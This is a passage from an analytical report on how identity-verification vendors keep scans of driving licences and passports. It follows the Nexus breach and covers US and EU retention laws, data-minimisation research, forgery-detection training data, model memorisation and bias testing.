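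These cases can't show how often vendors fail to delete scans. The public hears about a vendor when a theft from it becomes known, and nobody knows how many other vendors had the same weaknesses. A break-in at a vendor that deletes its images properly may never make the news, because the thief has no images to sell. The IDScan.net theft might have stayed hidden for longer if the seller hadn't chosen a security reporter's licence as the free sample.

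The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security audited the face-matching equipment at airport checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the audit found the equipment's vendor could view and extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the agency knowing. This doesn't prove that the vendor extracted any. But if an agency doesn't know who can copy an image, it can't be confident that deleting its own copy removes the last one.

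### State laws on scanning and deletion

Several American laws require businesses to check or record a customer's identity but don't limit how long they can keep the scan. Keefner gives the example of Illinois, where cannabis shops must put every customer's identity document through an electronic scanner and can't just have a clerk look at it. The law sets no retention period for the image.

Other laws require retention. In Maine, an operator of a kiosk for buying cryptocurrency must keep transaction records for at least three years. Maine Legislature's *Record retention* (2025) lists the customer's name, address, date of birth and licence number, any recordings of the transaction, and "any biometric data collected". The list doesn't include an image of the licence, so an operator could arguably comply by keeping only the number. This section doesn't require operators to collect biometric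 data, but an operator that switches on face matching must keep the results for at least three years.

At least 27 states have passed laws that require age checks on adult websites. Louisiana's law, the first of this kind, and the Texas law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025 prohibit a site or its vendor from retaining identifying information after an age check. Arizona's HB 2112 also forbids keeping the evidence used in the check. Krebs describes it as one of the few laws that clearly do so, which understates how common such clauses are. All three laws apply to websites, so they would not have protected someone who showed a licence at a car-hire desk or a cannabis shop. The vendor Zyphe points out that the evidence from Nexus suggests the stolen scans came from in-person checks like these.

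A person in Texas may have a clearer right to have an ID scan deleted after visiting a pornography site than after hiring a car. One likely reason is that the website laws had to survive complaints about privacy and free speech, while there has been little public argument about businesses scanning licences at counters.

California's law on scanned identity cards prohibits businesses from keeping or using the information except for limited purposes such as verifying age, complying with a legal requirement or preventing fraud (Mullin, 2026, *Why Are Gay Bars Building Databases Of Their Patrons?*). The state's general privacy law also requires the businesses it covers to tell people how long they intend to keep each category of data, or how they decide that period.

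The exception for fraud is open to interpretation. Several bars in San Francisco use PatronScan, which scans identity cards and lets venues share information about customers they have flagged. According to EFF, the company keeps details of all customers for 21 days and of flagged customers for up to five years. These details include each customer's name, date of birth, photograph, gender and postcode, and when they entered particular bars. Mullin doubts that this business model complies with California law. A bar can reasonably want to recognise someone who started a fight, but that doesn't explain why it needs 21 days of records about everyone else.

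IDScan.net's support page *Cannot Collect any Information About the Customer* explains which settings to use in states that require a business to discard all personal data after a scan. The software could therefore already discard the data, but the business had to know that the law applied and change the settings.

### Biometric laws and licence photographs

Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws on biometric data that limit how long it can be kept. These laws generally don't cover a driving licence, even though it has a photograph of a face.

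The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers scans of "face geometry" but expressly excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier. It requires companies to destroy biometric identifiers once the purpose of collecting them has been achieved, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Texas requires destruction within one year after the purpose expires, with exceptions, and Washington allows companies to keep biometric identifiers only as long as reasonably necessary. Keefner notes that the Texas and Washington limits apply to face geometry and similar identifiers, not to a photograph of a licence.

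A vendor that matches a selfie to a licence therefore has to delete the biometric template but may be free to keep both pictures. IDScan.net's *Biometric Data Policy* repeats the Texas deadline for biometric identifiers. Entrust likewise keeps biometric data for a shorter period, up to one year, than the photographs, which it keeps for up to three years.

This protects people less than it appears to, because anyone with the photograph and ordinary face recognition software can quickly make a new template. The template is useful mainly for recognising a face. A thief would usually prefer the image of the licence, which these laws let the vendor keep, because it also shows the name, address and licence number.

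The laws may still help indirectly: if using face matching means a business must obtain consent and delete data on time, the business has a reason to leave it off when it only needs to know someone's age. But Nexus was selling pictures of documents, and a limit on templates would not have removed any of them.

### Federal rules and the letter from Congress

American banks have a narrower federal duty than banks in the EU will have from July 2027. Under the US customer identification rule, a bank that relies on a document must keep a description of it for five years. The description includes the document's type, number, place of issue and any issue and expiry dates. The rule doesn't require a copy, though a bank may have other reasons to keep one, such as investigating fraud.

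The comparison weakens the claim that supervisors cannot do their work without pictures of passports, although many American banks keep images anyway.

NIST, the federal standards institute, publishes guidelines on digital identity. Under the current version, SP 800-63-4, identity services must limit personal information to what they need for tasks such as verifying a person and preventing fraud. They must also assess the privacy risks of copying documents and of their retention schedules. But the guidelines set no general deadline for deleting a document image. They are written for federal agencies' online services and are voluntary for other organisations, such as car-hire companies.

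On 23 November 2026, a bipartisan group of four senators and two House members wrote to the heads of IDScan.net, Persona Identities, CLEAR, Intellicheck and ID.me. They asked how each company collects, stores, shares and protects data, whether it sells the data, and whether it had suffered a breach involving government identity documents in the past year (Otto, 2026, *Bipartisan lawmakers press ID verification companies on Nexus breach*). The lawmakers also warned that cybercriminals may use AI to exploit flaws that software makers don't yet know about (Maui Now, 2026, *Schatz, colleagues press ID verification companies on data privacy practices*).

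In the letter, lawmakers urged the companies to limit the collection, retention and sharing of personal information "where possible". They also told IDScan.net's chief executive that the consequences of the theft "may be widespread and persistent" (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). The letter can't compel the companies to delete anything, but their answers could help Congress write a law that requires deletion.

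CLEAR told Otto that its members choose to join and can delete their data at any time, and that it does not sell their sensitive data. ID.me said that it meets the government's security standards as a supplier to 24 federal agencies and never sells users' personal information. Neither statement included a retention period. Persona declined to comment, and the other two companies did not respond to Otto.

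A right to request deletion suits a service that people knowingly join, but is of little use to somebody who hands a licence to a car-hire clerk and has never heard of IDScan.net. These customers can't choose the vendor either, so competition between vendors is unlikely to protect them unless the businesses that buy the scanners care about deletion. This lack of protection is the best reason for a legal duty to delete. The law would need exceptions for records that another law requires and for particular disputes, but a general exception for "fraud prevention" could let businesses keep nearly everything.

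Federal law restricts the copying of US military identity cards, so IDScan.net's VeriScan software automatically deletes images of them unless the customer turns that setting off. It still keeps scans of ordinary driving licences by default. Otto lists military Common Access Cards among the documents on Nexus, so the deletion setting may not have protected everyone. Those records could have come from organisations that had turned it off, from before it existed, or from text that the software kept without the image.

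## Do the checking models need more data than the check does?

The software behind an identity check may use far more personal data than the check itself, because it has to learn from examples what genuine and forged cards look like. A vendor can therefore delete every scan as soon as a check is over and still hold a large collection of identity documents. A wine shop needs one card for a few seconds, whereas the company Incode entered a forgery-detection contest in 2025 with models trained on 130,000 images of authentic documents.

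The pictures customers submit are an obvious source of training examples, but training is a separate purpose and needs its own justification. The main argument for keeping them is that a vendor with fewer examples will miss more forgeries and turn away more honest customers, perhaps more often in some groups than in others. Whether that is true depends on which data the vendor gives up.

### Who can see the data

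Staab and colleagues describe three roles in machine learning. A client supplies data, a collector gathers it, and a server trains and runs the model. In a document check, these are usually the customer, the relying party and the vendor. If the customer photographs the card in the vendor's own app, the vendor is both collector and server.

During training, the vendor builds the model from many people's documents. During inference, the finished model judges a new document. Staab and colleagues list six points at which an intruder or a dishonest company could see data:

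| Point | Example in a document check |
|---|---|
| Training data on arrival | Full images of past customers' licences |
| Training data after preparation | The same images, cropped or masked |
| New data on arrival | The photograph a customer has just taken |
| New data after preparation | The crop that the relying party sends to the vendor |
| Stored data | Saved images and extracted fields |
| The finished model | Traces of the training documents |

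A limit applied early usually protects the data at later stages too. If a limit applies only to the finished model, the customer has to trust everyone who handled the data before that.

A vendor can remove whole records from its training data or remove details from each record. If it trains on 10,000 licences instead of 100,000, it fully protects 90,000 people but does nothing for the other 10,000. Their risk may rise, because a model trained more often on the same examples is more likely to memorise them. If the vendor covers the name on all 100,000 licences, everybody gets some protection. It can also make a detail less precise, such as by replacing a date of birth with the age range "30 to 39".

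Some techniques limit the data that leaves a person's device. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. The passport stays on the phone, although the company that receives the changes can sometimes extract training examples from them. Federated learning also suits forgery detection badly, because the forged documents used in training must be labelled as forged, and forgers are unlikely to provide those labels.

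Differential privacy takes effect later, during training, by adding carefully measured noise that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. But the developer then needs more training data to reach the same accuracy, so a vendor that uses it to protect people whose passports it already has could end up collecting more of them.

### Finding the smallest training set

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turned the legal rule into an optimisation problem. Picture the training data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact. A second table of the same size, *B*, marks every entry as kept or removed. The developer looks for the *B* that keeps the fewest entries while satisfying this condition:

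J(θ̂) − J(θ*) ≤ α

*J* is a model's average error on the full original data. θ* is the model trained on every entry, θ̂ is the model trained only on the entries *B* keeps, and α is the largest loss of quality the developer will accept. *B* applies to individual entries, so the developer can keep one person's income and remove another's.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a table of realistic size. Even a table of ten people with ten facts each has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions of *B*, or about 10³⁰, and testing each version means training a new model. Ganesh and colleagues therefore fixed the number of entries to keep and used approximate methods to search for a good selection.

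Most of the data added little to the model's accuracy in a test on records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. Keeping 18.75% of the entries reduced accuracy by only 2%, and keeping 6.25% reduced it by 5%.

The results also make the legal test harder to apply. When the researchers ran one method five times, removing 75% of the bank data each time, the largest overlap between any two of the remaining datasets was 25.51%. Many different selections worked about equally well, so a developer can't claim that one of them is the necessary data. Almost any single entry may be dispensable if enough others remain. The equation also doesn't set a value for α, so a company that refuses to accept any loss of accuracy could use the equation to justify keeping nearly everything.

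A smaller dataset doesn't always protect people much better. Ganesh and colleagues also tested 1,797 images of handwritten digits. For each image, an attacker who had the complete original ranked the reduced images by how well they matched it. The score was 1 if the right image came first, a half if it came second, and so on. Even with about 20% of the data left, the average score for most methods was close to 1. The test favours the attacker by supplying the original, but a thief with an old copy of somebody's passport would have the same advantage.

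The researchers then changed the method to prioritise removing the details that most distinguish one image from another. This cut the attacker's score on the digits by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. The number of deleted entries is therefore a poor measure of privacy, and a developer who wants minimisation to protect privacy has to design for that directly.

### Asking for less when the model makes a decision

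Earlier research by Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, looked at how much data a trained model needs about a new person. The researchers made the facts that people supply less precise. They trained a decision tree, a simple model made of yes-or-no splits, to imitate the original model. The splits showed which differences mattered to the decision. If the model treated everyone between 30 and 39 alike, people could give that range instead of an exact age. The researchers widened the ranges until the model's answers changed too often.

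Goldsteen and colleagues tested four datasets, on income, nursery applications, loans and marital happiness. The model for marital happiness could work without one of the facts and with only two categories for race. Allowing 2% of its answers to change reduced the number of distinct records in a test set of 2,446 from 2,085 to 222, so most people's records now matched someone else's. Goldsteen and colleagues report that the disclosure risk fell from 0.788 to 0.047. Their formula and record counts give about 0.85 and 0.09, which is still a large drop. When they allowed no answers to change, the risk barely changed.

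Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, had the model ask for one sensitive fact at a time and stop once the remaining facts could no longer change the answer, or were unlikely to. In their example, a lender scores every fact from −1 to 1 and approves a loan if this total is at least zero:

job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income

An applicant whose job scores 1 gets the loan without revealing anything else, because the other two facts can reduce the total by at most 1. Another applicant's job scores −0.9, so the result still depends on the other two facts. If that applicant's location scores 1, the total falls to −1.4. The lender can then refuse the loan without asking about income, which can add at most 0.5.

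In tests on standard datasets, some people could reveal as little as 10% of their sensitive information without making the model less accurate. A bank could use this method when deciding whether to lend to a customer it has already verified. The method is less useful for the verification itself, because it relies on people telling the truth about the facts they reveal.

### Why forgery detection is different

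These studies mostly used tables in which each column recorded a specific fact, such as income or age. A developer could remove a column and measure how much worse the model performed. In a photograph of a licence, the evidence of forgery may be a few pixels around one digit, and the forger chooses where they are. If the software always ignored the expiry date to minimise data, forgers would soon learn to change the expiry date.

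Software can also lose only a little overall accuracy while failing to catch any forgeries. If one document in 1,000 is forged, software that accepts everything is right 99.9% of the time but catches no forgeries. A vendor that wants to minimise its data therefore has to measure missed forgeries and wrongly rejected documents separately, and set a limit for each.

The findings on data in tables suggest that developers often collect more than they need, and they give vendors a way to test whether they are doing the same. They don't show that a vendor could discard 80% of each passport image.

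### Training on imitation documents

Researchers can avoid using customers' documents by making imitations. They fill a blank template with an invented name and somebody else's face, then either use the digital image directly or print it on a plastic card and photograph it. Real documents are hard to share. Help Net Security's *Research shows identity document checks are missing key signals* describes a review of work from 2020 to 2025 in which more than 60% of studies relied on private data. Das and colleagues examined public forgery datasets and found only one that contained material from real identity documents.

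Software that does very well on imitation identity cards can do worse on real ones. A 2025 contest called DeepID gave its entrants the mock cards described in *FantasyID* (2025). *Privacy-Aware Detection of Fake Identity Documents* (Muñoz-Haro, Tolosana and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner scored 0.99 on the mock cards, where 1 means catching every forgery without a false alarm. It scored 0.72 on a company's private collection of official documents with the same types of forgery.

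The software may learn only what one laboratory's cards look like. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (2026) describes a detector trained on mock cards. In one mock collection, it flagged 2% of the cards meant to represent genuine ones as forgeries, but in another it flagged 99%. Both collections were imitations, so the detector had learned to treat one kind of imitation as genuine.

Altering real documents to protect their owners causes a different problem. A Brazilian dataset contains 28,800 images of real identity cards with the personal details replaced. According to *FantasyID*, the changes made the genuine images unsuitable for detecting manipulation, since every supposedly untouched card now showed signs of editing.

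The most useful comparison comes from another contest, which Tapia, Nieto and colleagues organised and describe in *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (2025). In the first track, teams trained their models on 12,000 images of imitation cards and forgeries of them. In the second, they could add any data they had, including private collections of real documents. The organisers tested models from both tracks on the same 23,851 images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Panama and Mexico.

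The results use the equal error rate, which is the error rate when forgery-detection software is set to accept forgeries at the same rate as it rejects genuine cards. The last column of the table shows a stricter setting, at which only 1% of forgeries pass.

| Entry | Training data | Equal error rate | Genuine cards rejected at the strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragons, winner of the first track | Imitation cards | 11.34% | 61% |
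| Incode, winner of the second track | 130,000 authentic documents, plus forgeries | 6.36% | 23% |
| Organisers' model 1 | Private genuine cards, private forgeries | 6.07% | 24% |
| Organisers' model 2 | Private genuine cards, public forgeries | 7.10% | 23% |
| Idiap, second track | Imitation cards, 48,000 real documents, some forgeries | 31.94% | 88% |

Real documents appear to matter a lot. At the strict setting, the best software from the first track would turn away about 610 of every 1,000 honest customers, compared with 230 for the winner of the second. The two teams also used different kinds of model, so the documents may not explain the whole difference.

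But a large collection of real documents didn't guarantee a good result. The research institute Idiap did far better in the first track, with an equal error rate of 14.12%, than in the second, where it added 48,000 real documents. Those documents came mainly from Switzerland and its neighbours, while the test cards were Latin American. All three teams that entered both tracks did worse in the second, which allowed private data. A vendor can't assume that keeping millions of documents from one region will help it check cards from another.

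The organisers trained two models of their own on the same 65,000 or so genuine images. The first also used private forgeries, while the second used forgeries from public research collections instead. The second model's equal error rate was only about one percentage point higher, and it did slightly better at the strict setting. This weakens the case for keeping customers' fraudulent documents but doesn't remove it, because the organisers had produced the test forgeries for research, and a criminal's newest technique might look quite different.

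A vendor may also need fewer genuine documents than these collections contain. Das and colleagues describe a method that adapts an existing detector to a new country using documents from 50 people. Its average equal error rate was 3.10%. The original detector still needs training data, but a vendor could plausibly pay 50 volunteers in each new country instead of keeping every customer's card.

### Training on pieces of real documents

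Muñoz-Haro and colleagues propose a compromise in which a bank or government office shares only small squares of its real documents. They demonstrated it on 47 Spanish identity cards:

1. They photographed the cards with three phones at different heights and in different light, and made forgeries by printing the cards, displaying them on a screen or pasting false details onto them.
2. They covered some or all of the sensitive details with black rectangles.
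3. They cut each image into squares of 64 or 128 pixels a side and discarded any square that was more than 80% black.
4. They discarded a random tenth of the remaining squares and gave the others random file names, so that nobody could easily put the card back together.

This produced 922,057 squares from 2,000 images. When the researchers used the larger squares and covered every sensitive detail, the genuine cards yielded about 39% as many squares as they did with nothing covered. A company can train a detector on the squares and give it to the bank, which can run it on complete documents without sending them out.

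The detector had equal error rates of 8.90% and 13.84% on two other collections, which contained types of forgery it hadn't been trained on. These results are encouraging, but Muñoz-Haro and colleagues point out that the supposedly genuine cards in both collections were imitations. The tests therefore don't show how well the method would work on official documents from another country.

Shuffling the squares also removes the layout of the card. Software given only the squares can detect strange ink around a digit, but it can't detect a signature in the wrong place or a date on the front that differs from the one in the barcode. A vendor would need a separate test for those errors, and could base it on the card's published layout without keeping anybody's document.

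*PADCore* (2026) describes a detector that also works on squares and that developers can retrain in a few minutes when they find a new type of forgery. A vendor could then train the detector on a forged document soon after catching it, and might not have to keep the whole image for a training run months later.

### What a model remembers

Deleting the training images doesn't necessarily delete everything the model learned from them. An attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person's document was in the training set, or even recover parts of the document. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues give this risk as one reason not to train on whole cards.

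The risk seems greatest for software that reads documents and answers in words. In 2024 Francesco Pinto and colleagues tested AI models that answer questions about a picture of a document. When the researchers removed the answer from the picture, the models could sometimes still give it because they had memorised it during training. Some of these answers were personal details that had appeared only once in the training data.

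A forgery detector usually returns only a score, so it reveals much less to an attacker than a document reader does. Before releasing a document reader trained on customers' passports, a vendor should test whether the reader can repeat those customers' details, particularly if a copy will go on every customer's phone.

Imitation documents don't entirely avoid the problem. The software that generates them may have learned from real cards, and Staab and colleagues warn that such software can memorise its examples, especially when it has few of them. The imitation cards in the contest had invented names, but their faces came from public collections of photographs, and at least some presumably belonged to real people who never agreed to appear on an identity card.

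The training data for general-purpose AI models may include identity documents that nobody meant to provide for that purpose. In 2025 Rachel Hong and colleagues examined a small part of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions gathered from the web for training AI models, and found passports, driving licences and birth certificates. The documents' owners may have posted them years earlier for another reason, or someone else may have done so. A company that downloads such a collection has no relationship with these people and can hardly ask each of them for permission.

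A provider may promise not to train on the licences a relying party sends, but that promise doesn't cover documents the provider had already taken from the web.

### The Yoti decision

In March 2026 Spain's data protection agency fined the vendor Yoti €950,000 over its digital identity app. The decision dealt with face templates, videos from liveness checks, and fraudulent documents that Yoti kept to train its software.

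A face template that an app uses to recognise its user falls under the GDPR's strict rule on biometric data. If the company relies on explicit consent, people must have a real choice. A person who has to agree to the template to use the app has little choice, unless they can prove the same thing another way.

Yoti kept the liveness videos for 30 days. The check takes seconds, so the company needs a separate reason to keep them longer. Fraud investigation is a plausible reason, since a victim may not notice a false account for weeks. But it applies to only a small share of the videos, and a vendor could keep the suspicious ones and delete the rest.

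The fraudulent documents are the hardest part of the case. Forgers keep changing their methods, and a vendor that deletes every forgery it catches may fail to recognise the next one from the same source. But keeping a forged passport raises a privacy concern, because it may carry the name and number of somebody whose identity the forger stole. That person has never dealt with the vendor and doesn't know it has the document. A vendor could preserve much of the evidence by keeping only the altered area and covering the personal details. The contest results suggest that public examples could replace some of the evidence this would lose.

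Yoti has appealed the decision and withdrawn its app in Spain. The industry's trade association has warned that the decision could also cause problems for the EU's digital identity wallets. A wallet has to check that the person using it is its owner, and face recognition is one of the easiest ways to do that. If every such use needs explicit consent and an equally good alternative, wallet developers will have to provide that alternative.

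The warning is weaker where the phone does the matching and never sends the template or video anywhere, because the developer can argue that it holds no biometric data. A company that stores videos on its own servers can't make that argument, which is also irrelevant to keeping forged documents for training. The appeal may settle some of these points. Until then, a vendor operating in Spain would be unwise to treat training as part of the service the customer asked for.

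### Keeping data to test for bias

Minimisation can make software less fair. Ganesh and colleagues point out that methods for removing redundant records tend to remove those of people who resemble the majority. The remaining records belong disproportionately to minorities, who then bear more of the risk if somebody steals the data. If a method instead removes rare records because they are easy to identify, the model learns less about the people in them.

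As with age estimation, a good average can hide a high error rate for one group, and a vendor can't detect it without knowing which group each person belongs to. In the contest that Tapia and colleagues ran, cards from Panama were the hardest in both tracks. The first track included no imitation Panamanian cards, so an honest Panamanian customer would be more likely than others to have a real card rejected.

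Testing requires real documents, even if training can do without most of them. Das and colleagues tested public models on 136 images of genuine documents. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini rejected none of them at its ordinary setting, but with so few images, its true rate of wrongful rejection could be as high as 2.68%. By the same calculation, a vendor would have to check about 370 genuine documents without wrongly rejecting any to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,700 to show that it is below 0.1%.

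The vendor needs that many documents for each group it wants to compare. Comparing men and women from ten countries takes 7,400 documents for the 1% limit and 74,000 for the 0.1% limit. This need is the best argument for keeping more data than a single check requires. But a test set of that size is far smaller than an archive of every customer's scan, and the vendor can keep it separate from its training data.

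For some tests the vendor doesn't need to keep the images. It could record the result of each check with the issuing country, the sex on the card and an age range, then delete the image. A sudden rise in rejections for one country's cards would show up in these records. The records wouldn't show whether the rejected cards were genuine, so someone would have to examine a sample of those cards' images before the vendor deleted them.

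Race and ethnicity are more difficult because most identity cards don't state them. The vendor would have to ask people or guess from their portraits, and either way it would create sensitive data that the check doesn't need. This matters most in face matching, because a model trained on few dark-skinned faces may compare them less reliably. Leaving race out of the records doesn't make such a model fair, because the difference in reliability comes from the pictures.

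The EU's AI Act allows developers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary. The developer must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other companies, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

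These conditions make it hard to justify keeping every customer's passport in case a bias test needs it later. A vendor could instead recruit volunteers from each group, tell them what the test involves and pay them for their time. Volunteers may be more patient than ordinary customers and take better photographs, so the vendor would still have to check its results against a small sample of real cases.
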